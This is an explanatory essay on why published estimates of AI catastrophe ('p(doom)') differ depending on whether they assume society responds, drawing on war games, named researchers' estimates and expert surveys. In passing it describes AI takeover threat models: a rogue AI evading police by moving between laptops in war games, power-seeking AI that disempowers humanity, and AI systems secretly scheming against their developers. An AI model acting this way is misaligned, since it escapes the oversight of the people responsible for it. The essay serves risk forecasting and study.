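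Something similar happens in the roughly 100 war games that Kokotajlo's team has run, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China agree to shut AI down in many games, though not most, and that they often do so only after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue, when it is usually too late. About four games ended with most data centres switched off, a secret government project still running on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI moving between people's laptops to avoid the police.

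Players often agreed to a shutdown after a disaster had already begun, so comparing games with and without a shutdown could make shutdowns look useless. The earlier example of AI that may be hard or easy to control had the same pattern, with catastrophe in 25% of the futures with a response and 20% of those without. The overall sum is still correct in such cases, but the gap formula gives 0.5 × (20 − 25) = −2.5 points, as if the response made things worse.

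To measure the response's effect, the forecaster has to compare the same futures with and without it. Of the 500 futures with a response, 125 end in catastrophe, or 25%. Without it, 250 of those same futures would have, or 50%. The response therefore lowers the risk by 25 percentage points in the futures where it happens. Because it happens in half of all futures, it lowers the overall risk by 12.5 points, from 35% if something prevents the response to 22.5%.

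The same correction could move Kokotajlo's gap in either direction. In the example with a 60% overall risk, the 65% applies to futures in which nobody carries out the plan. Futures in which the two governments do carry it out might have been more dangerous than that without it, since it may take frightening accidents to bring them together. If the risk in those futures would have been 80% without the plan, the plan lowers the overall figure by 6.5 points instead of 5. But governments capable of such an agreement may also be unusually competent and cope better than most even without one. If the risk in those futures would have been only 40% without the plan, the plan lowers the overall figure by 2.5 points.

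About ten of the war games came closer to isolating the plan's effect, because the organisers told the players at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A, so no disaster had to happen first. Kokotajlo said these games went much better on average. In roughly two of them, however, the countries restricted computing power without opening their research to inspection, made little progress on alignment, and lost control of AI after a new administration lifted the restrictions. Ten games are far too few to test an estimate of 15%. The players also know they are in a game, and one of them may decide whether the AIs are misaligned.

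### Futures that fit two plans or none

The formula assumes that every future belongs to exactly one entry on the list, but one plan can turn into another. Kokotajlo says that Plans B, C and D could each be a fallback after negotiations fail. He also now wishes that the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. That future would start close to Plan C and turn into Plan A. If a forecaster counted it under both, the probabilities would add up to more than 100%. One way to avoid this is to sort futures by which plan is in force at a particular point, such as the day when AI systems can do all AI research by themselves.

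The words "or something like it" cause a related difficulty. One participant in an online discussion with AI Futures Project proposed "Plan A*", which would severely limit the supply of AI chips while letting researchers keep improving their algorithms. Kokotajlo's team prefers to let the number of chips grow and restrain the algorithms. If the 5% to 20% includes variants like Plan A*, the risk paired with it must be an average that includes those variants, but Kokotajlo gave his 15% for "doing Plan A".

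It is also unclear when a plan counts as done, because governments can abandon an agreement after they sign it. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators mistakenly approve a dangerous AI system, and second most likely to fail because the deal breaks down. If his 15% includes breakdowns, the risk under a deal that lasts must be lower. For example, the plan might have a one in four chance of breaking down, with a 45% risk if it does and a 5% risk if it doesn't, which averages to 15%. Someone who multiplied the 5% by the chance that governments *sign* a deal would leave out the risk from breakdowns.

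A response could also do harm if it breaks down. If countries kept building data centres during a slowdown and then started racing again, they would have far more computing power than before, and might make a year's worth of progress in a month. Under Plan A, each country would therefore be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. If both hesitated because this would hurt their own economies, a broken deal could be more dangerous than no deal.

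Other writers divide up the future differently. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes a report in which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher consider four scenarios and prefer one called "Off Switch and Halt". A forecaster with consistent beliefs would reach the same overall probability from these four scenarios as from Greenblatt's five plans. Calculating it both ways is an easy check, since different totals mean that at least one input is wrong.

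A list of futures can also leave one out. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement objected that none of its scenarios has the US government simply take over the AI companies, despite strong political motives to do so. Suppose the person behind the invented table for Greenblatt's plans agrees, gives such a takeover a 10% chance, and reduces the other chances in proportion. The five original plans then contribute about 41 percentage points of risk instead of 45. The takeover scenario adds between 0 and 10 points, depending on how safely the government would run the companies, so the overall risk would be between about 41% and 51%.

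## Which assumption lies behind the best-known estimates?

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo gave separate risk estimates for different plans, so readers can see which plan each number is based on. Most well-known estimates are single numbers, and readers have to infer the baseline from whatever else the estimator said. That gets harder each time an estimate is repeated, because people tend to reword everything except the number.

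### How Rohin Shah's 90% changed

In August 2019, Asya Bergal and two other researchers interviewed Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Bergal asked how likely it was that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research". Shah answered 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, though he worried that this was far too confident (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, 2019).

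AI Impacts researchers later wrote two versions of the answer, and Shah's newsletter carried a third, *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. Longtermists think that protecting the far future is a moral priority, and many of them work on existential risk.

| | What has a 90% chance | Whose extra work the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal's question | "things go well" | "us doing safety research" |
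| AI Impacts' summary | AI doesn't cause human extinction by working against people | "current longtermists" |
| Bergal's post about the interview | AI systems "will be safe" | Nobody in particular |
| Shah's newsletter | AI "would not cause x-risk" (existential risk) | "longtermists" |

The middle column covers quite different events. If AI systems took over and kept people alive as pets, things would not have gone well, but humanity would not be extinct.

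Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually, so that researchers would see problems while they were still small and would fix them properly instead of patching them and carrying on. He also expected companies to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else, and he described longtermists as one of many groups that would argue for caution. His 10% risk estimate therefore includes most of the expected response and excludes only what longtermists would add, although Bergal's post, in the right-hand column, could easily suggest that AI would be safe even if nobody did anything about it.

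Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been collecting estimates of AI risk, complained in the comments on Bergal's post that they were hard to compare because everyone seemed to include different things in the risk. He quoted three of the wordings and pointed out that if the 90% applied to all of them, Shah must see almost no chance of AI going badly without killing everyone. Shah replied that the summary's wording was the best of the three. He had asked AI Impacts to add a note to the transcript saying that he was considering only AI systems with goals that aren't ours.

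The question's baseline, a future without more safety research, was one of several reasons Shah thought of that danger when making his estimate. He believed that technical research mattered mainly for misaligned AI, so the question led him to think of the risk that such research would reduce.

Shah also told readers not to take the 90% too seriously, since at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%. Those figures imply risks of 20% and 5%, a fourfold difference. Only AI Impacts' summary mentions that he gave the 90% before taking other researchers' opinions into account, which makes it an independent impression.

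### Shah's overall estimate

Later in the same comments, Shah gave an unconditional figure of 1 in 20. He reached it by starting from his 1 in 10 "conditioned on no action from longtermists" and supposing that their work could halve the risk. He called the 1 in 20 "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10. He guessed that the risk might fall to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 if longtermists did a surprising amount. He expected their extra work to achieve less than their initial work had, and didn't think it would lead others to do much more.

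Ord's estimate for AI is also 1 in 10, but it already allows for the expected response, so it should be compared with Shah's 1 in 20. Shah compared their estimates assuming that artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person across most tasks, arrives this century. On that assumption, Ord's estimate was 1 in 5 and Shah's was still about 1 in 20. Shah didn't think the fourfold difference was large, given how uncertain both numbers were.

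Shah then revised his estimates to account for "discontinuous takeoff", in which AI jumps from below human level to far above it within, say, a week. In the interview he had put the chance of doom in such a world at about 70%, with great uncertainty. He now thought this possibility should perhaps add 5 percentage points to his estimate without longtermists and 4 points to his overall estimate, raising them to about 15% and 9%. Longtermists would remove only one of the five added points, whereas he had supposed they could remove half of the original ten. This makes sense if a sudden jump leaves longtermists little time to use what they have learned.

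Another commenter joked that people might have to stop citing Shah as an optimist. Shah replied that the people who cited him that way probably had much higher numbers in mind. He guessed that the median at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might be around 50%, but that even 5% would put him on the pessimistic side at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Shah now leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. In an interview recorded in December 2025, he told Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically misaligned goals by default. He thinks the arguments make this plausible and justify a great deal of work on preventing it, but they don't lead him to expect it. One reason is that companies train models by reward on tasks lasting a week at most. He thinks this is more likely to teach a model to seek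 short-term reward than to pursue the long-term goals that would lead it to seize power.

This doesn't update the 90%, because Shah was talking about what goals AI systems will have, not about extinction. The interview's introduction contrasts his view with that of people who expect misalignment "without a massive effort", which is also a different condition from no further work by longtermists. Someone who doesn't expect misalignment by default might give it a 10% or a 40% chance.

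### Estimates that include the expected response

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six claims about the period up to 2070:

- People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at important tasks (65%).
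- They have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build safe systems of this kind than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, but this doesn't make the result a business-as-usual figure. Carlsmith says the fourth claim could fail because he expects many "warning shots", or smaller accidents, and damage would reach a trillion dollars only if "we haven't responded to those adequately". He also expects market pressure and regulation to encourage caution. On the fifth claim, he thinks it's possible that "the world gets its act together" after the damage. His estimate therefore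 averages over good and bad responses. In a May 2022 note, he raised it to more than 10% and again called it his "overall probability".

How people respond to accidents affects the estimate. If they ignored every accident, and this raised the fourth and fifth probabilities to 90% each (an invented figure), the product would be about 16% with the other four unchanged. That is three times Carlsmith's original result.

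Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, has given figures for both cases. In an online discussion in 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% "with realistic efforts to avoid it", which is his overall probability, and at perhaps 50% with no policy effort. He then corrected the comparison, saying the 50% was closer to his estimate for takeover by AI systems that humans build, if nobody tried to avoid it. His overall estimate for that event was 15%, and the other 7 points came from takeovers by systems that earlier AI had built. On these figures, the efforts he expects remove 70% of the risk from human-built systems (35 of 50 points), rather than the 56% implied by comparing 50% with 22%.

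Christiano was uneasy about the 50%. He found it hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation, and doubted that the idea of a world with "no effort" was fully coherent. He thought the risk might be 80 to 90% if nobody made any effort for the indefinite future. His answer about policy assumed only that governments wouldn't pass a lot of new laws against AI. Police forces and armies could still use AI to enforce existing laws.

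### Estimates that assume the response fails

Christiano was replying to a commenter who put the chance of extinction, takeover or disempowerment at 95% or more if AI governance is "non-existent or mostly ineffective". The commenter thought building a transformative AI was somewhat easier than aligning one, and therefore expected things to go badly without radical changes in society. The commenter was much less sure how likely those changes were and gave no probability for them.

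Christiano at first thought the 95% was conditional on nobody making any policy effort. The commenter explained that it was conditional on people having tried something that wasn't enough for the actual size of the danger. Catastrophe is then likely almost by definition, and humanity could escape it only through what the commenter called "luck or miracle". If the danger turned out to be small, modest measures would be enough and the condition wouldn't apply.

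The 95% and Christiano's 50% are therefore answers to different questions. Christiano still thought the gap reflected a real disagreement, because he had very little idea how serious the takeover problem would be and was not persuaded by the arguments that takeover would happen by default.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a different condition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". They are close to certain of this, but people might not build it, so the claim isn't a prediction that everyone will die. One reader, answering a critic of the book, pointed out that they deny about four times in it that doom is inevitable. Someone who put the risk at 98% once such a system exists, and the chance of anybody building one this way at 60%, would arrive at a risk of about 59%.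 Someone who thought that current techniques could never produce superintelligence might accept the whole argument and still give catastrophe a very low overall probability.

A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* objects to estimates that assume superintelligence is built with present techniques, because whoever builds it will use the techniques of that time. Such an estimate might greatly overstate the risk. The commenter also expects others to quote the estimate as a prediction of what will happen if the world continues on its current path, which some people consider much less dangerous.

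Christiano made a conditional statement when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could then die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an article about p(doom) estimates, quotes this. He may have become far more pessimistic since giving his 22% estimate in 2023, but the two statements would also be consistent if he still expected alignment to improve in time.

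### Figures with no stated baseline

*p(doom) ranges from 10 to 99 depending on who you ask*, a collection of estimates from podcasts, lists Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, at about 10%. Another table lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10 to 25%, with only his job title beside the figure. Neither entry shows whether the estimate accounts for the safety work that the man's own company will do. If Pichai's does, 10% is the danger that remains after Google's safety work; if it doesn't, the danger he expects is probably smaller. Hinton's two figures don't show whether he accounts for future safety work either, since they differ in how far he defers to other people.

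Sometimes the words accompanying an estimate help show which kind of probability it is. The same collection quotes the AI safety educator Robert Miles, whose estimate is 90 to 99%, as saying "My mainline prediction is doom". A mainline prediction is what someone thinks will actually happen, so this looks like an overall probability. The phrase "by default" is less useful. Scott Alexander, whose estimate is around 20%, says that he is "not entirely convinced we won't get alignment by default", but this reason for hope about the technology could support either kind of probability.

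### What goes wrong in a list

Someone compiling a table of p(doom) figures could enter five people at around 10%:

| | What the number measures | Does it count the expected response? |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a hundred years | Yes |
| Shah, 2019 | Extinction caused by AI that works against people | Yes, except for extra work by longtermists |
| Christiano, 2019 | How much AI risk reduces the expected value of the future | Yes, except for a concerted effort by longtermists |
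| Carlsmith, 2022 (more than 10%) | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Yes |
| Pichai | "Doom" | Not stated |

Christiano's entry comes from Shah's newsletter, which adds that longtermists could reduce the 10% to 5%. Shah gave the same two numbers for himself, but Christiano's measure the loss in the future's expected value, which is not simply the probability of catastrophe. A 10% loss could come from a 10% chance of losing everything or from the certainty of a slightly worse outcome. Readers of the newsletter also objected that part of Christiano's argument showed which possible worlds contain most of the value, not which are most probable.

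The people who publish lists of estimates know about some of these difficulties. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often don't specify a time horizon. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* also warns that "conditional framing" varies. It groups people by whether they think external controls on AI are sufficient, which shows more of their reasoning than a ranking by number would.

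PauseAI's list also includes familiar risks for comparison, such as one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a BASE jump every week for a year, and a shark attack. Listing them together makes the numbers look more alike than they are. The chance of a shark attack is for one year, while most estimates of doom cover decades or have no date. The odds in Russian roulette also stay the same whether or not anyone publishes them, but several of the AI estimates already assume that people will react to the danger.

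A list may also be wrong. The podcast collection puts Kokotajlo at around 20%, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in July 2026 that, under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on people. The 20% figure is closer to the 15% he gave for a world that carries out Plan A.

Ranking people by such figures can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose that Ana and Ben agree that the risk is 60% if safety efforts stay as they are, 30% under strict national laws and 10% under an international treaty. They disagree only about what people will do:

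| | Risk | Ana's chance that it happens | Ben's chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts stay as they are | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Strict national laws | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Treaty | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Overall risk | | 26% | 49% |

An interviewer asks Ana how dangerous AI is. She wants to warn people about the path they are on, so she gives her business-as-usual probability of catastrophe, 60%. Ben gives his all-things-considered probability, 49%. A list of these answers would make Ana look more pessimistic than Ben, although her all-things-considered probability is about half of his.

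If Ben shared Ana's view of what people will do, he would report 26%, which is 34 points below her 60%, even though they agreed about everything. The gap could reach 50 points if Ben were certain of a treaty and reported 10%, but no more, because a weighted average always lies between the highest and lowest risks that go into it. Yudkowsky and Soares's condition puts the highest risk near 100%, and a future in which nobody builds superintelligence might put the lowest near zero. A spread from 10% to 99% therefore doesn't prove that people disagree about the technology, though many certainly do.

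Mixing baselines can also make a calculation wrong. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) lists Ord's 10% in a table with two expert survey results, 18% and 5%. McAleese then notes that Ord's figure already takes a large future effort into account, and that the risk would probably be far higher without any effort to align AI.

McAleese wanted to know whether delaying superintelligence would make humanity safer, so he needed to estimate the risk if someone built it immediately. He guessed 90% or more if nobody had ever worked on alignment, and 50% given the limited work done by 2022. He also guessed that each further year of research would remove about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. If he had started from Ord's 10% and subtracted a point a year, the risk would have reached zero in ten years, but he would have counted future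 research twice, because Ord had already allowed for it.

### Should people use the term at all?

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King recommends abandoning the term. He thinks explicit probabilities sound strange to most people, which makes an unfamiliar danger easier to dismiss. He would tell a general audience "It's risky" instead. One commenter partly disagreed, recalling that many people had rejected longtermism because it seemed to let a minuscule probability justify almost any expense. The commenter thought the argument became more persuasive when its supporters stressed that the probability was not minuscule.

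Yudkowsky's wish for "action-conditional doom" reflects only one of his five objections to p(doom). He adds that people who give the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen, that forcing a rough intuition into a number may distort their thinking, and that most people have no training in making calibrated forecasts. He also thinks that people use p(doom) socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

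A listener would learn more about the response from this than from a bare p(doom). But commenters on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* found the question unclear in other ways. One asked whether "policy" meant a United Nations treaty, rules made by American regulators, or the conduct of the people who run the leading AI companies. Another asked whether a policy must cut the risk to 10%, 1%, or zero to count as one that "prevents" extinction.

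A defender of the question compared it to asking how to fix a door. If the hinge is broken, the answer is to replace it, and nobody needs to hear how likely that is to work. Someone else replied that predicting the future is much harder than fixing a door. Nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for the next 50 years, but people could still have discussed which policies made peace more likely.

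One commenter defended numerical estimates as necessary for planning, arguing that anyone who works on preventing an AI takeover should have a model that gives at least a rough probability of one. The commenter constantly considers how the risk changes if AI systems are scheming (secretly working against their developers) or if a responsible company has a three-year lead. Another comment makes a similar point using Greenblatt's plans. To decide whether to work on a future like Plan A or one like Plan D, people have to estimate how much their work would change the risk in each.

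Like Yudkowsky when he asks for action-conditional doom, these commenters want estimates that depend on what people do, but they disagree with him about whether rough numbers help. The second commenter thought "What's your P(AI takeover)" was a perfectly reasonable question, and that it would be crazy never to give an overall estimate when discussing the risk. But the commenter considered that estimate less useful for decisions than the separate probabilities that go into it.

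## Do experts answer differently when the assumption is stated?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new safeguards, and again if they made a reasonable effort. For the gravest risks, the average estimate was roughly half as high with the reasonable effort, so the experts evidently believe that safeguards would help a good deal. It is harder to find out what they would have answered if nobody had given them an assumption.

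### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds, they see the others' anonymous answers and can revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The experts came from 37 countries. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine worked at leading AI companies.

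They considered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to misaligned AI, over the five years to September 2030. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and did so under two scenarios:

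- **Business as usual:** organisations and governments keep to their existing practices and "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations".
- **Pragmatic mitigations:** they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy around the world, all of which are far short of extinction. One expert noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the losses would reach the financial threshold even if society as a whole were flourishing.

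The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
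| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI that is good at things like deception or designing weapons, whether or not anyone misuses it. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. Misalignment is the closest category to an AI takeover, but even a misalignment catastrophe could be a very large financial loss.

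Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, only five reached 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

These probabilities don't give an overall probability of AI catastrophe. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% with independent risks and 10% with risks that always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this overall probability, and they warn against inferring it from the separate figures.

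### What could explain the fall

Saeri and colleagues found a statistically significant reduction for all 24 risks. The same experts rated both scenarios, so the reduction can't be due to one group being more pessimistic than another. But an expert who sees the two scenarios together can easily tell which one should get the lower number. Someone with no clear idea of how much mitigations would achieve might still take off 5 or 10 points, because leaving the answer unchanged would seem odd.

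One participant noticed a shift of about 5 points for overreliance on AI and asked how much "cognitive bias" there was in choosing a round number. Another gave a 10% chance of catastrophe from loss of human agency under business as usual, and 5% with mitigations. Such answers may reflect careful thought, or only a judgment that mitigations help somewhat.

Higher risks also have more room to fall, since a risk of 8% can't drop by 10 points. Saeri and colleagues say that their design can't separate this effect from a belief that some risks are easier to reduce. Comparing proportions helps a little. If mitigations removed the same 44% of every risk, the risk from competitive dynamics would have fallen from 16.6% to about 9%, but it fell to 7%. The extra drop may come from the scenario itself, since the race is already less reckless if developers and governments make sensible efforts. The difference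 could also be chance, because few experts answered. The 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics under business as usual runs from 12% to 21.6%.

For some risks, the loose definition of catastrophe probably made the fall in probability between the two scenarios smaller. Several experts thought AI-assisted scams or cyberattacks were already doing enough damage to pass $100 billion within five years, whatever anyone did. If five of the 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks had given 100% in both scenarios, they alone would have added 6 percentage points to each average. If the experts had rated the risk of extinction instead, they might have expected mitigations to remove a larger share of it, or a smaller share if they thought cheap measures stop only ordinary accidents.

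The Delphi method also means the experts' final answers are not purely independent. By the third round, they had seen charts of their colleagues' ratings and read their comments.

### Different ideas of "pragmatic"

Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short on purpose. They feared that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even experts didn't know. In a pilot test, six experts took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic measures for the near future. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may still have imagined different policies, and the written comments show that they did:

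- For misalignment, one expert expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress and forcing companies to adopt basic internal security.
- For dangerous capabilities, another listed controls on computing power, compulsory tests before release, and incident reporting.
- For loss of human agency, an expert had in mind labels showing where content came from, removal of harmful material, and screens offering users a choice.
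- For cyberattacks, one thought the pragmatic course was for all sides to have the same capabilities and reach a kind of equilibrium.
- For power centralisation, another assumed that the measures would target safety and leave competition law alone.

Slowing AI progress is a far more ambitious response than adding labels, so the 9% for misalignment averages over different policies as well as different opinions about whether they would work. Someone objected to the words "cost-effective" because they thought measures chosen for their low cost would still leave substantial harm. They compared AI to nuclear power, where people don't economise on safety.

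One expert, commenting on false information, saw "no realistic chance" that states would give companies enough reason to act. This comment is about whether the mitigations will happen, but the scenario asked participants to assume that they would. Any rating affected by such doubts falls somewhere between a conditional probability and an overall one.

The term "business as usual" was also somewhat vague. A company that adds safeguards to each new model could be continuing its existing practice or implementing additional mitigations. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have fallen further because mitigations "might already be underway". But measures already in place belong to both scenarios, so they shouldn't cause a difference unless experts counted them only in the scenario with additional mitigations.

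The wording of the assumption became looser as the results spread. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the full definition but also describes the results as what experts expect "under current trajectories", which could include safety spending that keeps growing. MIT Sloan's wording, "without additional intervention", is close to the original. In a University of Queensland press release (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, introduces the results with "If no action is taken to reduce risk", which, taken literally, would rule out the existing practices that the experts were told to assume.

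### No overall probability

Saeri and colleagues asked for probabilities of catastrophe only under the two scenarios. They didn't ask how likely each scenario was, or how likely catastrophe was overall, allowing for what people would actually do. All 272 experts also chose the three risks that most concerned them, with no scenario specified, but those answers contain no probabilities.

Readers therefore can't work out the experts' all-things-considered estimates. For dangerous capabilities, if one of the two scenarios must come true, an expert who gave the average estimate for each and thought pragmatic mitigations 30% likely would put the overall risk at about 19% (0.7 × 21.5 + 0.3 × 12). An expert who thought them 70% likely would put it at about 15%. The range of possible estimates is wider than this, because governments could also do much more than is pragmatic, or companies could abandon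 safeguards they already have.

The experts also didn't say whether they expected the future to look more like business as usual, so it would be a mistake to report either 21.5% or 12% as their forecast.

### Comparing the future with a huge safety effort

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built a different assumption into a survey in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied (Bensinger 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*).

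The first question was how likely the future was to fall drastically short of its potential value because people hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety. The second was how likely such a shortfall was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

A note explained what "enough" research meant. Respondents were to compare the real future with that of an otherwise similar world that put a huge effort into technical safety. In that world, for example, ten thousand top researchers might run as simulated brains on fast computers and work together for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built human-level AI.

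The research question therefore measures how much of the overall risk more research could remove, rather than the overall risk itself or business-as-usual risk. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance of losing most of the future's value given the research that people will actually do, and that a huge effort would cut this to 10%, they should answer about 20%. Ord's one in three was also roughly the difference in risk between two levels of effort, but Ord started from the risk if people carry on as before, while Bensinger's respondents started from the future they expected.

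Some people gave very different answers to the two questions. One respondent put 20% on losing most of the future's value through too little research and 90% on losing it through AI that goes against its deployers' intentions, because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another, who gave 10% and 12%, pointed out that developers might ignore the research's recommendations. A low answer to the research question can therefore come from someone who is very worried about AI but doesn't think research alone would be enough.

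Even with the detailed note, respondents imagined different scenarios. The one who gave 50% and 70% had pictured research going "much better" rather than the ideal effort. Another was unsure whether the ten thousand researchers would build the AI themselves or give a blueprint to others, who might not follow it. That respondent assumed a blueprint and gave 15%, but would have given about 30% if the researchers built the AI themselves.

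The note also included an instruction to assume that the technology caused no other changes to the world, which is the kind of supposition the "do" notation describes. One respondent reasoned instead that a civilisation willing to pause everything for such a project must be willing to sacrifice competitiveness, and that this willingness would remove most of the risk. Another suspected that a world with so much safety research would also put far more effort into governance, and didn't know how to treat this. Despite the instruction, both found it hard to change one response and keep everything else the same.

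Bensinger advised caution about the averages. About 38% of the recipients answered, people with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and many respondents added caveats that the numbers don't reflect.

### Surveys that leave the response unstated

Respondents to the largest survey were not told what to assume about efforts to reduce the risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey ran in October 2023, and its questions were nearly identical to those of 2022 and mostly the same as those of 2016 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

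One question in the series asks researchers to divide 100% among five kinds of impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 the median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%. The 2023 survey included four questions about such outcomes. DailyAI reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave these outcomes at least a 10% chance, and it quotes AI Impacts' comment that the answers were consistent. The four questions didn't test different assumptions about safety research or regulation, so the consistent answers don't show which assumptions respondents made.

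A researcher who reads the question as an ordinary forecast will include the expected response, as Ord did, but one who reads it as a question about how dangerous the technology is may leave the response out. Suppose 100 researchers all believe the risk is 10% under business as usual and 5% overall. The median answer is 10% if 60 of them give the business-as-usual figure, but 5% if only 40 do. The reported risk would halve because 20 people read the question differently, even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

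The AI Impacts and Delphi surveys asked about different outcomes over different periods, so the AI Impacts median and the Delphi figures should not be read as overall and business-as-usual estimates of the same danger. A change of outcome can matter much more than a change of baseline. Saeri and colleagues note that estimates from forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, using a threshold of about 800 million deaths. The estimates for their own two scenarios differ by a factor of about two, while the highest tournament figure is less than a tenth of the lowest Delphi figure.

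### Forecasts that depend on progress or policy

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs such tournaments, also attaches conditions to some of its questions. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question concerned the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. Forecasters answered it for a world of slow AI progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and for a world of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

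| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The condition is about how fast AI progresses, so forecasters could still expect whatever response from society they thought likely. Some wrote that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before so many people died. Others feared that rapid progress would leave too little time for policy to adapt. Each figure therefore averages over possible responses, as an all-things-considered probability does, but it assumes a particular pace of progress, either slow or rapid.

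Deliberately slowing AI development would cut the risk by 2100 to a fifth, as the table might suggest, only if the reason for slow progress made no difference. Progress could be slow because the technical problems proved hard, investors lost interest, or governments agreed to restrain it. Under an agreement, a company might secretly break the rules, or another country might refuse to sign. But the agreement might also bring inspections and safety research that wouldn't exist if progress had merely stalled.

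The survey also included forecasts of one government response, restricting the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would do this by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Some who expected an early restriction pointed to powers in the European Union's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action.

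The institute's definition of this response was much stricter than anything in the Delphi study. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. The order didn't meet the definition because Anthropic had already released the models. A strict definition lets people tell afterwards whether the response happened, but it can exclude a government action that does much the same thing. "Pragmatic mitigations" would probably include the order, but also so many other measures that two people might never agree on whether the scenario had come true.

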